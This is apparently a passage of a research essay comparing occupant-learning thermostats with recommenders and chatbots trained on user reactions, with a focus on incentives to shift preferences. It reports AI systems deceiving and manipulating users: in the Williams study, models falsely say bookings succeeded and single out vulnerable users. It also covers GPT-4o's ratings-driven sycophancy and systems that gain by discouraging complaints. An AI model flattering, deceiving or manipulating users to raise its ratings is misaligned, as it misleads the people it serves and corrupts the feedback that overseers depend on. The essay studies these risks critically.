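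A heating company could make the same mistake by choosing each week's set-point according to the predicted score for the entire season. Krueger and colleagues found that meta-learning, in which an outer training process adjusts how a system learns, can also bring out a hidden incentive. In their experiments, adding it could lead a system to raise its performance by changing its users. Systems with meta-learning sometimes failed the tests for this behavior, as did Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, but both passed with the paper's proposed remedy.

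Retraining is messier in practice than in the proof because predictions are inaccurate, users come and go, and companies filter and reorder the system's recommendations. Any of these could stop a system from getting near the long-horizon optimum. Carroll and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied how large these effects are.

#### Training finds the policy

An incentive is a property of the objective, but training may not find the policy that best achieves that objective. Ward and colleagues give an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the objective is to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents learned to run there and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. The objective gave the agents an incentive to get the coin, but by the behavioral test they didn't intend to get it.

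The thermostat would also need enough data to detect its effect on preferences. An extra 0.9 °C for a week raises the neutral temperature by 0.18 °C, which changes the average comfort vote by only about 0.09 points at the slope that de Dear and Brager found in air-conditioned buildings. If individual votes vary by about one point, detecting the difference with reasonable confidence would take nearly a thousand independent votes at each of two set-points. A controller in a small office might never learn this effect, but one that pooled data from thousands of buildings could learn it within weeks. This suggests that the premise is most likely to hold for the systems with the most users. Experiments are needed to determine whether recommenders and chatbots have learned anything similar.

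If all four premises are true, the system will change people's preferences to raise its score. This need not harm them, as the heat wave shows. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) goes further, arguing that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so the task is to govern it.

### Choosing a baseline

Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to inaction. For a thermostat, the obvious form of inaction is to switch the cooling off, but this also shapes preferences. Suppose the room would then be at 30 °C. With a = 0.2, an occupant who starts out preferring 24 °C would prefer 27.5 °C after four weeks. The k = 0 controller keeps the room at 24 °C, and she still prefers 24 °C. Because her preference would have developed differently under inaction, the controller has influenced her. It also has an incentive for influence in the broad sense, because matching her preference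 is its only optimal policy, although it would gain nothing by changing her preference.

The answer depends on the baseline. The operator could instead ask how the occupant's preference would have developed if the room had stayed at 24 °C, or if the previous manager had still been running it at 22 °C. The table shows her neutral temperature after four weeks and how far it is from each baseline.

| Controller | Neutral temperature | Compared with cooling off | Compared with a fixed 24 °C | Compared with a fixed 22 °C |
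|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 24.0 °C | −3.5 °C | 0 | +1.2 °C |
| k = 1, one-week horizon | 24.4 °C | −3.1 °C | +0.4 °C | +1.6 °C |
| k = 1, g = 0.9 | 25.1 °C | −2.4 °C | +1.1 °C | +2.3 °C |

If we measure influence against switching the cooling off, the controller that deliberately makes her uncomfortable influences her least, and the one that does nothing but satisfy her influences her most. This is a good reason not to use distance from inaction as a measure of harm.

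Inaction is also hard to define online. Researchers who study whether social media algorithms amplify certain content have compared them with feeds in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, other recommender systems and having no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues count recommending news as inaction in their clickbait example, but admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. They still think the concept is useful for theory, and advise designers to be more cautious about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

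The narrow definition avoids part of the problem. An instrumental control incentive depends on whether changing someone's preferences would affect the score, and one can establish that without deciding what would have happened otherwise. But the remedy proposed by Farquhar and colleagues still requires a baseline. They train a system as if the sensitive part of the world, such as the user's preferences, developed independently of the system's actions, so the designer has to specify how that part would develop. They suggest simulating a trustworthy default policy, using a rule for how preferences normally change, or assuming that preferences stay as they are now. For the thermostat, these could correspond to the previous manager's 22 °C, a rule based on the weather, and a constant 24 °C.

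The far-sighted controller leaves the occupant's neutral temperature 0.7 °C higher than the one-week controller does, whichever baseline in the table is used. Both controllers have the same energy target and equipment, so the difference comes entirely from the far-sighted controller counting the later benefits of changing her preference. An operator could measure this difference by running the same controller with a one-week horizon in some buildings and a longer horizon in others, and wouldn't have to determine what would have happened without a controller.

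## Heating and cooling controllers that learn from occupants

In most buildings, an engineer or manager chooses the set-points, the target temperatures for heating and cooling. An occupant-centric controller works them out from data about the people inside. It usually has two goals, comfort and low energy use, and in the thermostat model these were enough to create an incentive to change the occupant's preferences. Whether a real controller has the same incentive depends on how it learns what people want and how far into the future it considers the results of its actions.

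### From sensors to set-points

The controller must first detect whether anyone is there. Motion detectors and cameras at the entrance detect people directly, while carbon dioxide levels and the number of phones on the Wi-Fi network provide a rough estimate.

The controller also needs evidence of what people want. A thermostat can record every manual override, such as someone turning it up two degrees at nine in the morning, but people rarely make them. Some systems therefore send short questions to phones or smartwatches, which gathers more evidence but interrupts people.

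Software then fits a *personal comfort model*, which predicts how one person will respond to a given temperature. For an invented office worker, the model might be

P(wants it warmer) = 1 / (1 + e^(T − 21))

P(wants it cooler) = 1 / (1 + e^(25 − T))

where T is the room temperature in degrees Celsius. At 23 °C each probability is 12%, so there is a 24% chance that she wants a change, the lowest the controller can achieve. In summer, a set-point of 24 °C would save energy but raise that chance to 32%. The designer has to decide how much energy is worth the extra eight points. If several people share the room, the controller can add up their probabilities.

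A reactive controller waits for a response and then changes the temperature. Rooms take time to warm up, so a predictive controller starts the heating before people arrive. How far ahead it needs to plan depends on how slowly the building responds, usually over hours. People can take weeks or years to adapt, so a controller that plans ahead may still ignore changes in their preferences.

### Which controllers could gain by changing preferences

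People may adapt to whatever temperature a controller gives them, but only some controllers would score higher as a result.

| Controller | What it assumes about preferences | Could it score higher by changing them? |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort formula fitted once | They stay the same | No |
| Formula that follows the weather | They change with the weather, whatever the controller does | No |
| Model refitted to recent votes and overrides | They change, for reasons the model leaves out | No, if it chooses each set-point only for the present |
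| Reinforcement learning, scored on one day's votes and energy use | They may respond to what happened earlier that day | Only through short-lived effects, such as contrast with the previous hour |
| Reinforcement learning, scored on a whole season | They may depend on temperatures weeks earlier | Yes |

A refitted model tracks changes in preference but doesn't identify their causes. Its data also cover only the temperatures the controller has used. If the controller has kept a room at 24 °C since spring, there are no recent votes at 22 °C to show whether the occupant would now like that better.

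In reinforcement learning, the source of the comfort score matters as much as how far ahead the controller plans. If the designer scores comfort with PMV and assumes a fixed level of clothing, the controller can't raise its score by changing what people prefer, however far ahead it plans, because PMV has no term for past experience. If the system measures clothing, a controller that plans far ahead could raise its score if a warm week led people to leave their sweaters at home. Only a controller scored on people's actual comfort votes could raise its score by changing the preferences themselves.

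A language model rewarded for reducing complaints could learn to write reassuring replies, much as a controller with a wall display could learn to show a false temperature.

### Trials in offices and student rooms

Yun, Lee and Steemers (2016), in *Extending the applicability of the adaptive comfort model*, tested a controller that follows the weather in offices around Seoul. Their two studies involved 807 office workers, but only 256 took part in the trial of the controller. The other 551 had earlier supplied 11,161 comfort votes, from which the researchers derived a formula for the cooling season:

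set-point = 0.238 × running mean outdoor temperature + 20.1

The running mean weights the previous day's average temperature at 0.2 and the previous running mean at 0.8, so a hot spell raises the set-point over several days.

In August and September 2013, the researchers applied the formula in two offices. They disabled the indoor controls and didn't tell the workers what had changed. The set-points ranged from 25 to 28 °C. The previous summer, one office had been set to 23 °C, and workers in the other had used remote controls to choose temperatures mostly below 24 °C.

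*Assessment of thermal comfort and energy savings in a field study* describes a similar trial in eight offices in Seville, Spain, with almost the same formula (0.24 × running mean + 19.3). Workers kept their thermostats and could raise or lower the temperature by up to 3 °C. The table shows the share of votes in the comfortable range, which in Seoul meant slightly cool, neutral or slightly warm.

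| Trial | Before | With the controller | Energy saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, office previously at 23 °C | 90% | 83% | 22% of cooling (estimated) |
| Seoul, office with remote controls | 94% | 87% | Not estimated |
| Seville, summer | 94% | 87.5% | 27.5% |
| Seville, winter | 79.5% | 81.6% | 11.4% |

Most people still voted within the comfortable range, but the share outside it roughly doubled in two of the three summer comparisons. The Seville comparison is somewhat biased against the controller, which took over in mid-July, so the earlier summer votes didn't cover the hottest weeks. In Seoul, losing the remote controls doesn't seem to have reduced comfort much, since votes fell by the same seven points in both offices. However, the office that lost them was also about a degree cooler during the trial.

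The Seoul results give little sign that workers adapted to the new temperatures. At the trial's average outdoor temperature of 24.8 °C, the formula predicts that people will feel neutral at 26.0 °C. The average vote was −0.33 at 23 °C and +0.18 at 24 °C, so workers felt neutral between those temperatures, close to what they'd had the summer before. A weekly breakdown of the votes would have shown whether they were getting used to the heat, but Yun and colleagues don't give one. They conclude that set-points should not exceed 27 °C.

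Clear, Friday and colleagues, in *Catch My Drift* (2014), studied a more gradual change and interviewed the people who lived with it. For about fifty days in the winter of 2013, they replaced the heating controls in the single rooms of eight students at Lancaster University in England. The new system's target temperature started near each room's usual level and fell by 0.2 °C a day, but never below 16 °C. A "Make it warmer" button raised the target by 3 °C for 90 minutes. The researchers didn't tell the students about their goal of saving energy.

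The radiators ran for less time in every room, which suggests an average energy saving of 42%, though the weather was also slightly milder than in the comparison period. Most rooms cooled only a little. Five students were broadly content with the system, and three of those five felt their comfort had improved. The other three students found it frustrating and were waiting for the study to end. They were used to leaving the radiator on and wearing light clothes indoors, and now had to press a button repeatedly to keep the heat on.

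However, the study hardly tested gradual cooling. The target temperature fell only if the room had reached it the day before, and insulation, heat from neighboring rooms and the students' own use of the button kept the rooms too warm to reach it. The falling target therefore stopped having any effect soon after the study began, and the students reacted mainly to the switch from continuous heating to heat on request.

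### Home thermostats that adjust in small steps

Google's Nest thermostat learns a household's schedule from its overrides. If people turn up the heat often enough, it adds the higher temperatures to the schedule, according to the company's *Improve energy savings with your Nest thermostat*. It can't easily determine why they turned up the heat. Clear and colleagues cite earlier research in which this led to overcomplicated schedules that didn't necessarily save energy.

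Nest commissioned the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research company, to evaluate its learning thermostat. *Evaluating the Nest Learning Thermostat* (Park, 2017) combined three studies and estimated that the thermostat reduces the gas used for heating by 6 to 7% compared with other modern controls. The few occupants who answered the survey reported no loss of comfort.

An optional feature, Seasonal Savings, saves energy by gradually lowering the schedule's heating temperatures in winter and raising its cooling temperatures in summer. The changes are a fraction of a degree a day, usually about 1 °C in total. Google's *Learn about Seasonal Savings* says users "may never even notice", since the biggest changes usually come when they are asleep or away. If someone turns the temperature back up, the thermostat makes smaller changes next time, according to Nest's *What is Seasonal Savings*.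 In the version Park evaluated, any adjustment by the user stopped the reductions. Google has offered the feature to all Nest owners in the United States and Canada except Quebec, as ITPro reported in *Google makes Seasonal Savings free for all Nest owners*. Energy Trust of Oregon's *Market Transformation Study of Thermostat Optimization Services* lists similar services from ecobee and Resideo.

A rule of this kind treats the lack of an override as permission to continue. Suppose a man prefers 21 °C but doesn't bother to change the thermostat until the room is 1.5 °C too cold. A controller that lowers the temperature until he overrides it will get down to 19.5 °C. That is the lowest temperature he will tolerate without acting, and it would be lower if the thermostat were harder to use.

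The best independent test took place in Oregon, where Energy Trust, a nonprofit that funds energy-saving programs, paid Nest for each household that enrolled. Its *Nest Thermostat Seasonal Savings Pilot Evaluation* (2017) compared a randomly chosen group of thermostats, most of whose owners were offered the feature, with a control group. In winter, 78% of owners who were offered it accepted, and fewer than 5% of those later dropped out. Heating in the homes that accepted ran 4.75% less than it would have otherwise. In summer the saving was only 0.81%, because Oregon homes use little cooling. Park reports a similar winter saving of 4.5% in Britain, where 85% accepted, and a filing by the Californian utility SoCalGas reports 8.4%.

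In Oregon, set-points in the group offered the feature stayed about 0.3 °C below the control group's until the end of May. This shows that households didn't undo the changes, but not that they had come to prefer cooler rooms. The average reduction among those who accepted was only about 0.4 °C, so many may not have cared about the difference.

The published descriptions give no sign that the feature is meant to change people's preferences. It takes small steps and reacts to overrides, without predicting how people will adapt. But Nest did consider adaptation, writing in a white paper that spreading the changes over several weeks gives people time to adjust. The Oregon evaluators also advised Energy Trust to emphasize lower bills in its marketing, partly so that fewer participants would drop out or override the settings. The organizations therefore had a reason to influence what people accept,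 even if the algorithm was not designed to do so.

### The proposal for gradual set-point changes

Parkinson and colleagues want to change temperatures gradually across entire air-conditioned buildings. They note that many offices in the United States and Australia stay at about 22 °C all year, although PMV puts the comfortable range for summer clothing at roughly 24 to 27 °C. They expect that raising the set-point by as much as 5 °C at once would bring complaints, so they suggest programming buildings to follow the weather and seasons, moving toward the new temperature in small steps over a couple of weeks. They cite simulations in which each extra degree between the heating and cooling set-points cut a building's annual energy use for heating, cooling and ventilation by roughly 7 to 15%.

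The earlier toy model shows what "gradual" would have to mean. Suppose the room moves away from a worker's preferred temperature by r degrees a week, and her preference moves a fraction a of the way toward the room. The gap between them changes according to

gap next week = gap + r − a × gap

and stops growing when it reaches r/a. With a at 0.1 and the room moving by 0.1 °C a week, the gap never exceeds 1 °C. If she overrides the controller only at 1.5 °C, she will never do so, however far the temperature eventually moves. At 0.2 °C a week, she would override it in the fourteenth week.

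Raising the temperature by 5 °C in two weeks is far faster. If a is 0.1, a worker who initially preferred 22 °C would adapt by only a quarter of a degree in that time. If the temperature rose in daily steps, keeping it within 1.5 °C of her preference would require her to close nearly a quarter of the gap each day. Nobody has established how fast office workers adapt, but the northern migrants in China and the residents of German passive houses seemed to take years.

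The proposal is more plausible than these numbers make it seem, because many people don't prefer 22 °C to begin with. In the overcooled American government offices, the first few steps would have made most users more comfortable without any adaptation. Others could dress differently within a day or two. But the Seoul trial suggests that the last degrees would make some people uncomfortable.

Parkinson and colleagues say only that gradual steps "could be feasible". Their regression of comfort on indoor temperature compares different buildings, and few of the air-conditioned ones were warm. The researchers expect the same relationship to hold at higher temperatures, but question whether occupants of these buildings would adapt if the temperature followed the seasons. The trials in Seoul and Seville leave this unresolved because they switched from one control method to another without comparing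 a slow change with a fast one. A direct test would bring similar air-conditioned buildings to the same final temperature, some in one step and others over weeks or months, and survey the occupants long enough to see whether any difference lasts.

The steps in this plan follow a schedule, so no algorithm would gain by changing the workers' preferences, but the operator would still be trying to change them. If the workers were going to prefer 26 °C by next week anyway, there would be little reason to take weeks to raise the temperature to that level.

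### When occupants don't complain

The low dropout rate in Oregon is weak evidence that people were happy with Seasonal Savings, because the survey suggests that many who were less comfortable didn't drop out. Among 194 winter participants who remembered turning the feature on, 55% noticed a change in temperature, a third said it had made their home less comfortable, and 58% had overridden at least some of the settings. A fifth of the participants surveyed didn't remember turning it on. Even if none of them felt any discomfort, the share of surveyed participants who were less comfortable would be more than five times the dropout rate. Only about 5% of participants answered the survey, and unhappy people may have been more likely to respond, so the true ratio could be much lower.

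Overrides are an unreliable guide too, because a controller that counted each one as a complaint about its changes would often have been wrong. About a third of the people who had noticed no change in temperature overrode the settings anyway, perhaps because they were ill, had guests or always adjusted the thermostat when they came home. These people made up roughly a quarter of everyone who overrode the settings.

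The Lancaster interviews show that little can be inferred from one person's use of a button. A student the researchers call Luke pressed "Make it warmer" 1.4 times a day and was frustrated with the system. Kate pressed it 2.1 times a day and felt that her comfort had improved, but some nights she was a bit cold and left the heating alone because she couldn't be bothered to turn on her laptop. Chloe pressed it only 0.6 times a day. She said that it often didn't seem worth the effort, and that an unheated room was less uncomfortable than she had expected.

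When an occupant stops overriding the controller, it receives the same data whatever her reason. She may be content with both the old temperature and the new one. She may have adapted and now prefer the new one. Or she may be resigned: she would still choose the old temperature, but asking for it is too much trouble or has never worked. She may also be away from home, or share the thermostat with someone else who controls it.

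This matters most when a system learns from overrides over a long period. If each override lowers its score, the system could learn to respond so slowly that people stop trying to override it. It would then record fewer overrides, and comfort would appear to have improved.

Evaluators can make the same mistake. Energy Trust of Oregon's *Resideo Thermostat Optimization Pilot Evaluation Report* included no customer feedback. It estimated comfort from opt-out rates and the earlier Seasonal Savings surveys. The opt-out rate alone would have missed most of the discomfort the Nest survey found.

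An operator could distinguish these cases with an experiment at the end of the season. Every household would get a large, simple button that reliably changes the temperature, and a message saying that it works. The operator would then restore the old temperature in a random half of the homes and keep the new one in the rest. People who had adapted would turn the old temperature back down, those who had only resigned themselves to the new one would turn it up, and those content with either would leave the button alone.

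## Recommender systems and chatbots trained on user reactions

The concern about recommenders and chatbots is that training a system on people's reactions leads it to influence them, and that this influence changes what they want, not only what they click on or briefly believe. Either claim could be true without the other. A chatbot might learn to flatter its users without changing their preferences, and a television channel that ignored its ratings could still change its viewers' tastes.

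### What training on reactions produces

The earliest tests used simulated users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues modeled users whose preferences shifted with what they saw. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement learned to shift those preferences toward ones that were easier to satisfy. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2023), Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated the recommendation of political content. Their Q-learning system consistently learned to polarize users with its early recommendations, because it could then succeed more reliably with content that matched their new views.

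In both cases the researchers wrote the rule for how content changed the users, so the results aren't evidence about real people. They do support the premise that training can find a policy that influences users when one exists, which was doubtful for a thermostat in a small office. But simulated users make such a policy much easier to find, because they supply as much data as the system needs.

MusicLab, an experiment on real people, shows that reactions can reinforce themselves even without a trained system. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes how participants evaluated songs by unknown artists, ranked by the number of earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, and their popularity varied widely between groups that had started under identical conditions. Quality, as measured in a control condition, predicted success poorly.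 These groups resemble the two offices that started at 22 and 26 °C and both ended with a majority for "unchanged". But the experiment doesn't show that anyone's taste in music changed, because people may just have downloaded whatever was at the top of the list.

Lerman argues that platforms treat behavior as if it were preference or value. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) presents a model in which this alone produces an apparent change in preference. The user's interests are fixed. She decides deliberately whether to open a video, but how long she watches depends on impulse, and the system optimizes for viewing time. Suppose a tempting video holds her for 20 minutes on average and a useful one, which she values more, for 10. If she opens whatever the system recommends, it gets more viewing time by recommending the tempting video. To steer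 it toward the useful one, she has to open the tempting one less than half the time. Shirali shows that only users who look far enough ahead will find this worth the effort. From their viewing data, the others would seem to have developed a taste for tempting videos, although their interests have not changed.

#### Chatbots and user ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, who wanted things like emotional support or help with a booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users, for example by telling them that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone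 else. Further safety training, or a second language model that filtered out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

This experiment is closer to real use than the recommender simulations because the models learned the tactics on their own, in ordinary language. But the users were still simulated by language models, and the researchers decided how easily flattery or a lie would win them over.

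On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. In an earlier statement, the company said it had focused too much on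 short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

The GPT-4o case is the best evidence that training on real users' ratings can make a deployed chatbot more sycophantic. The evidence is limited because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no comparison of the model trained with and without the ratings. It also doesn't show that GPT-4o influenced people in order to get better ratings from them later. A thumbs-up comes right after the answer, so a system that optimizes only for the immediate rating can learn to flatter users, just as one that optimizes only for the next click can learn to show clickbait.

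Training for other qualities, such as warmth, can also make a chatbot more sycophantic, according to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. The researchers put the same questions to original models and to versions trained to be warmer, with and without a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. Comparing the two conditions separated mistakes made to agree with the user from mistakes made out of ignorance. A chatbot's sycophancy therefore does not prove that its developer trained it on thumbs-up ratings.

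Sycophancy has persisted since the GPT-4o episode, but it doesn't seem to be growing. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 short messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy showed no significant trend among models released since 2024.

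Part of this slant toward the choice a user already favors could be reasonable, since the user may want help thinking it through. The flat trend in sycophancy from older to newer models is more informative, because sycophancy should have risen if users always rated more agreement more highly and companies trained on those ratings without restraint. Either companies are limiting sycophancy, or users stop rewarding it beyond a certain point.

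### How sycophantic chatbots affect people

The most prominent study of the effects on users is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared advice from 11 models with advice from humans, then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants.

#### What the figure of 49% means

The paper and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* both report differences in percentage points as percentages. According to the paper, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Its figure for 3,027 general advice questions is 48%. On these questions, human advisers affirmed what the person was doing in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, so a rate 48% higher would be 58%. The preprint, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released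 under the same title, lists the counts. The rates for individual models range from 77% to 94% and average 87%, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate and more than double it.

The overall figure of 49 seems to be the average of this result and two others, 51% and 47%. The 51% is the share of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the models sided with the poster. The posts came from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and the researchers picked only those where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, which makes the human rate zero. A percentage increase over zero is undefined, so this difference can only be in percentage points. The models had to choose between two verdicts, and a model that answered at random would also have sided with about half of the posters, so we can't tell from the 51% alone whether the models showed flattery or poor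 judgment. The 47% is the share of statements about harmful or irresponsible conduct that the models endorsed.

Most replies to the advice questions neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved, and the headline rates leave these out. When they are included, the preprint's counts show that the average model explicitly approved in 25% of its replies and humans in 12%. The gap in explicit disapproval was larger, at 3% for the average model and 19% for humans.

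#### Effects on certainty, apology and the wish to return

In two of the experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both versions of the chatbot were polite, but one had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as the opposite.

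After the live chat, people who had talked to the affirming version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, and they rated their likelihood of returning to the chatbot with similar questions 13% higher. The effects on certainty and willingness to apologize were larger in the imagined disputes. Participants in those disputes also wrote a message to the other person, and 50% of those who had read the supportive reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

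The experiments measured beliefs and intentions right after a single exchange. They had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, participants' average rating of how right they were was about 5.2 with the affirming chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. Without a third group, we can't tell whether the first chatbot made people surer of themselves, the second made them doubt themselves, or both. The study shows that the chatbot's stance matters a great deal, but not that people would have been better off without a chatbot.

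The ratings show how easily a chatbot could learn sycophancy in training. Participants in the live chat rated the affirming chatbot's answers 0.46 points higher in quality. The paper's confidence interval implies that individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points, so about 150 ratings of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. The far-sighted thermostat would need several times as many votes to detect the effect it exploits, and the benefit would come only later.

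#### Advice that moves people away from their leanings

Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without a chatbot, and their results are more reassuring. In March 2026, about 1,500 Americans each faced ten of 30 decision problems, such as investing money, choosing how much of $3 to give a stranger or forecasting a company's earnings. They first said which way they were leaning. Depending on random assignment, they then decided on their own, talked for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or talked with one instructed to make them confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

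The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from that leaning. The final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by an average of 1.03 standard deviations without a chat, and by 0.81 after talking to the ordinary chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the outcome, 82% expected the gap to grow.

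The most likely reason is that even slanted advice contains information. A person leaning toward keeping all the money may hear three arguments for keeping it and two against, and the two against may be new to her. On problems with a correct answer, the chatbot made people slightly more accurate (by 0.12 standard deviations). On problems without one, it is harder to tell whether people made better decisions or only more similar ones. Either way, the chatbot influenced their decisions compared with having no chatbot.

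The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Cheng and colleagues compared more agreeable chatbots with less agreeable ones, and when Conlon and Schwardmann did the same, they found an effect in the same direction. Their more sycophantic version removed nearly all of the convergence, leaving a gap of about 1.0 standard deviations, but it did not push people further apart than they would have been on their own. The studies also used different kinds of problems. Few people take much pride in their forecast of a company's earnings, but someone who has argued with her sister may badly want to hear that she was right. Convergence on earnings forecasts is therefore weak evidence about how chatbots affect people in personal disputes.

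#### What users like

The studies seem to disagree about whether people want sycophancy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants preferred the affirming chatbot. In Conlon and Schwardmann's, participants found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again.

A third experiment helps reconcile the first two. Braden Hall and William Hart published it in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, and Lee (2026) describes the results in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*. Each of the 438 participants discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their views, one that challenged them, or a popular model with no special instructions. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one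 felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The model with no special instructions had much the same effects as the validating chatbot.

The three experiments suggest that people like agreement better than criticism, that ordinary chatbots already provide about as much agreement as people enjoy, and that adding more gains nothing. This would explain why the newest models are no more sycophantic than those of 2024. But Hall and Hart measured whether people enjoyed the experience, wanted to return and felt they had learned. They did not test whether people learned more, let alone whether their preferences changed.

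#### Whether people correct for flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect chatbots to be agreeable and discount what they hear, so sycophancy matters only when it exceeds what users are used to. In support, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than those who used it less.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested whether warning people about a chatbot's bias reduces its influence on them. All 2,610 participants talked to the same sycophantic chatbot, and one group saw a banner saying that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. People trusted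 the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its approval affected them just as much. People may learn something from regular use that they can't learn from a banner, or regular users may have been more discerning to begin with.

The benefit of slanted information also depends on the task. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot raised their confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm their guesses. In such tasks, people learn most from examples that disprove their guesses, and an agreeable chatbot is unlikely to provide them.

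### Whether the changes last

The experiments above ended within about an hour. Two others address longer periods, and their titles suggest opposite conclusions. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report the clearest case of something close to a lasting change of preference, since moral values affect how people rank outcomes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment in which even a sustained and deliberate attempt to persuade people achieved little.

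| Experiment | What it compared | What it measured | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Affirming and disapproving advice | Belief in being right; intentions to apologize and to return | Right after one exchange |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot, an ordinary one and a more sycophantic one | Choices, often for money; confidence | Right after a three-minute chat |
| Hall and Hart, as described by Lee | Validating, challenging and ordinary chatbots | Enjoyment, felt learning, wish to return, length of replies | During and after one chat |
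| *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* | Ordinary, confirming and disconfirming feedback | Discovery of a rule; confidence | Within about five minutes |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral values before and after chatbot interactions | Moral values | Long enough to call the changes lasting |
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* | Hidden persuasion by AI | Political views | Over eight weeks |

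The last two results could both be right. Most people have heard the main political arguments many times, and have friends and news sources that pull them back toward their usual views, but they may never have thought much about a particular moral question. The participants in the political study had also consented to possibly seeing persuasive information, which could have put them on their guard. Still, if eight weeks of intentional persuasion hardly changed people's politics, a chatbot that merely agrees with them probably won't make them want different policies.

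Neither study tested the preference for agreement itself, which a company training on user reactions would be most likely to affect. Someone who gets used to an agreeable chatbot might come to find ordinary disagreement harsh, much as lifelong residents of heated homes seem less tolerant of cold. The wish to return that Cheng and colleagues measured doesn't show such a change, because people could have enjoyed agreement just as much before the experiment.

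Researchers could adapt the office experiment with randomly assigned temperatures to test whether a chatbot changes which answers its users prefer. They would give people either an agreeable or a candid chatbot for several months. Afterward, everyone would choose between unlabeled agreeable and candid answers to the same new questions. The groups would then swap chatbots, and the researchers would check whether their choices shifted again.

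### Comparison with the evidence on temperature

The thermal studies include tens of thousands of people in rooms where many had worked or lived for months or years, but researchers seldom assigned them to those rooms at random. Most chatbot experiments are well randomized but last only a few minutes. The duration matters because a short exposure can have the opposite effect to a long one, as the hot days in Florianópolis suggested. A three-minute chat can't show whether a year with a flattering chatbot would leave people needing more agreement or tired of it.

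Almost all the difficulties of inferring preferences from reactions to indoor temperature also apply to recommender systems and chatbots. People who return to an agreeable chatbot may have learned that they like agreement, as southerners in China may have learned that they like heated rooms. People's existing preferences may also have shaped the system. Lee reports that Hall and Hart lean toward the view that people's wish for validation has made chatbots agreeable, rather than that chatbots have made people lazy thinkers. The same argument applied to buildings is that occupants feel neutral at the indoor temperature because they set the thermostat.

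Different kinds of judgment about a chatbot can disagree, much as different kinds of comfort judgment can. In Hall and Hart's experiment, the chatbot that people enjoyed most was not the one they felt they learned most from. In both fields, a system that learns from only one kind of judgment can score well on it and still leave people worse off by another.

The speed and extent of thermal adaptation don't predict how much recommender systems and chatbots can change people's preferences. Thermal adaptation is partly physical, so the body limits how far it can go, but there is no known physical limit on how sure a person can become that she was right. Political views seem to resist change for social reasons, which may do little to protect an opinion that someone has discussed only with a chatbot.

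Chinese migrants seemed to get used to better heating quickly and worse heating slowly, but we can't assume that people adapt to chatbots the same way. This difference in speed appeared only where people agreed on which conditions were better. To apply it to chatbots, we would first have to decide whether the better chatbot is the one people enjoy or the one that makes them think.

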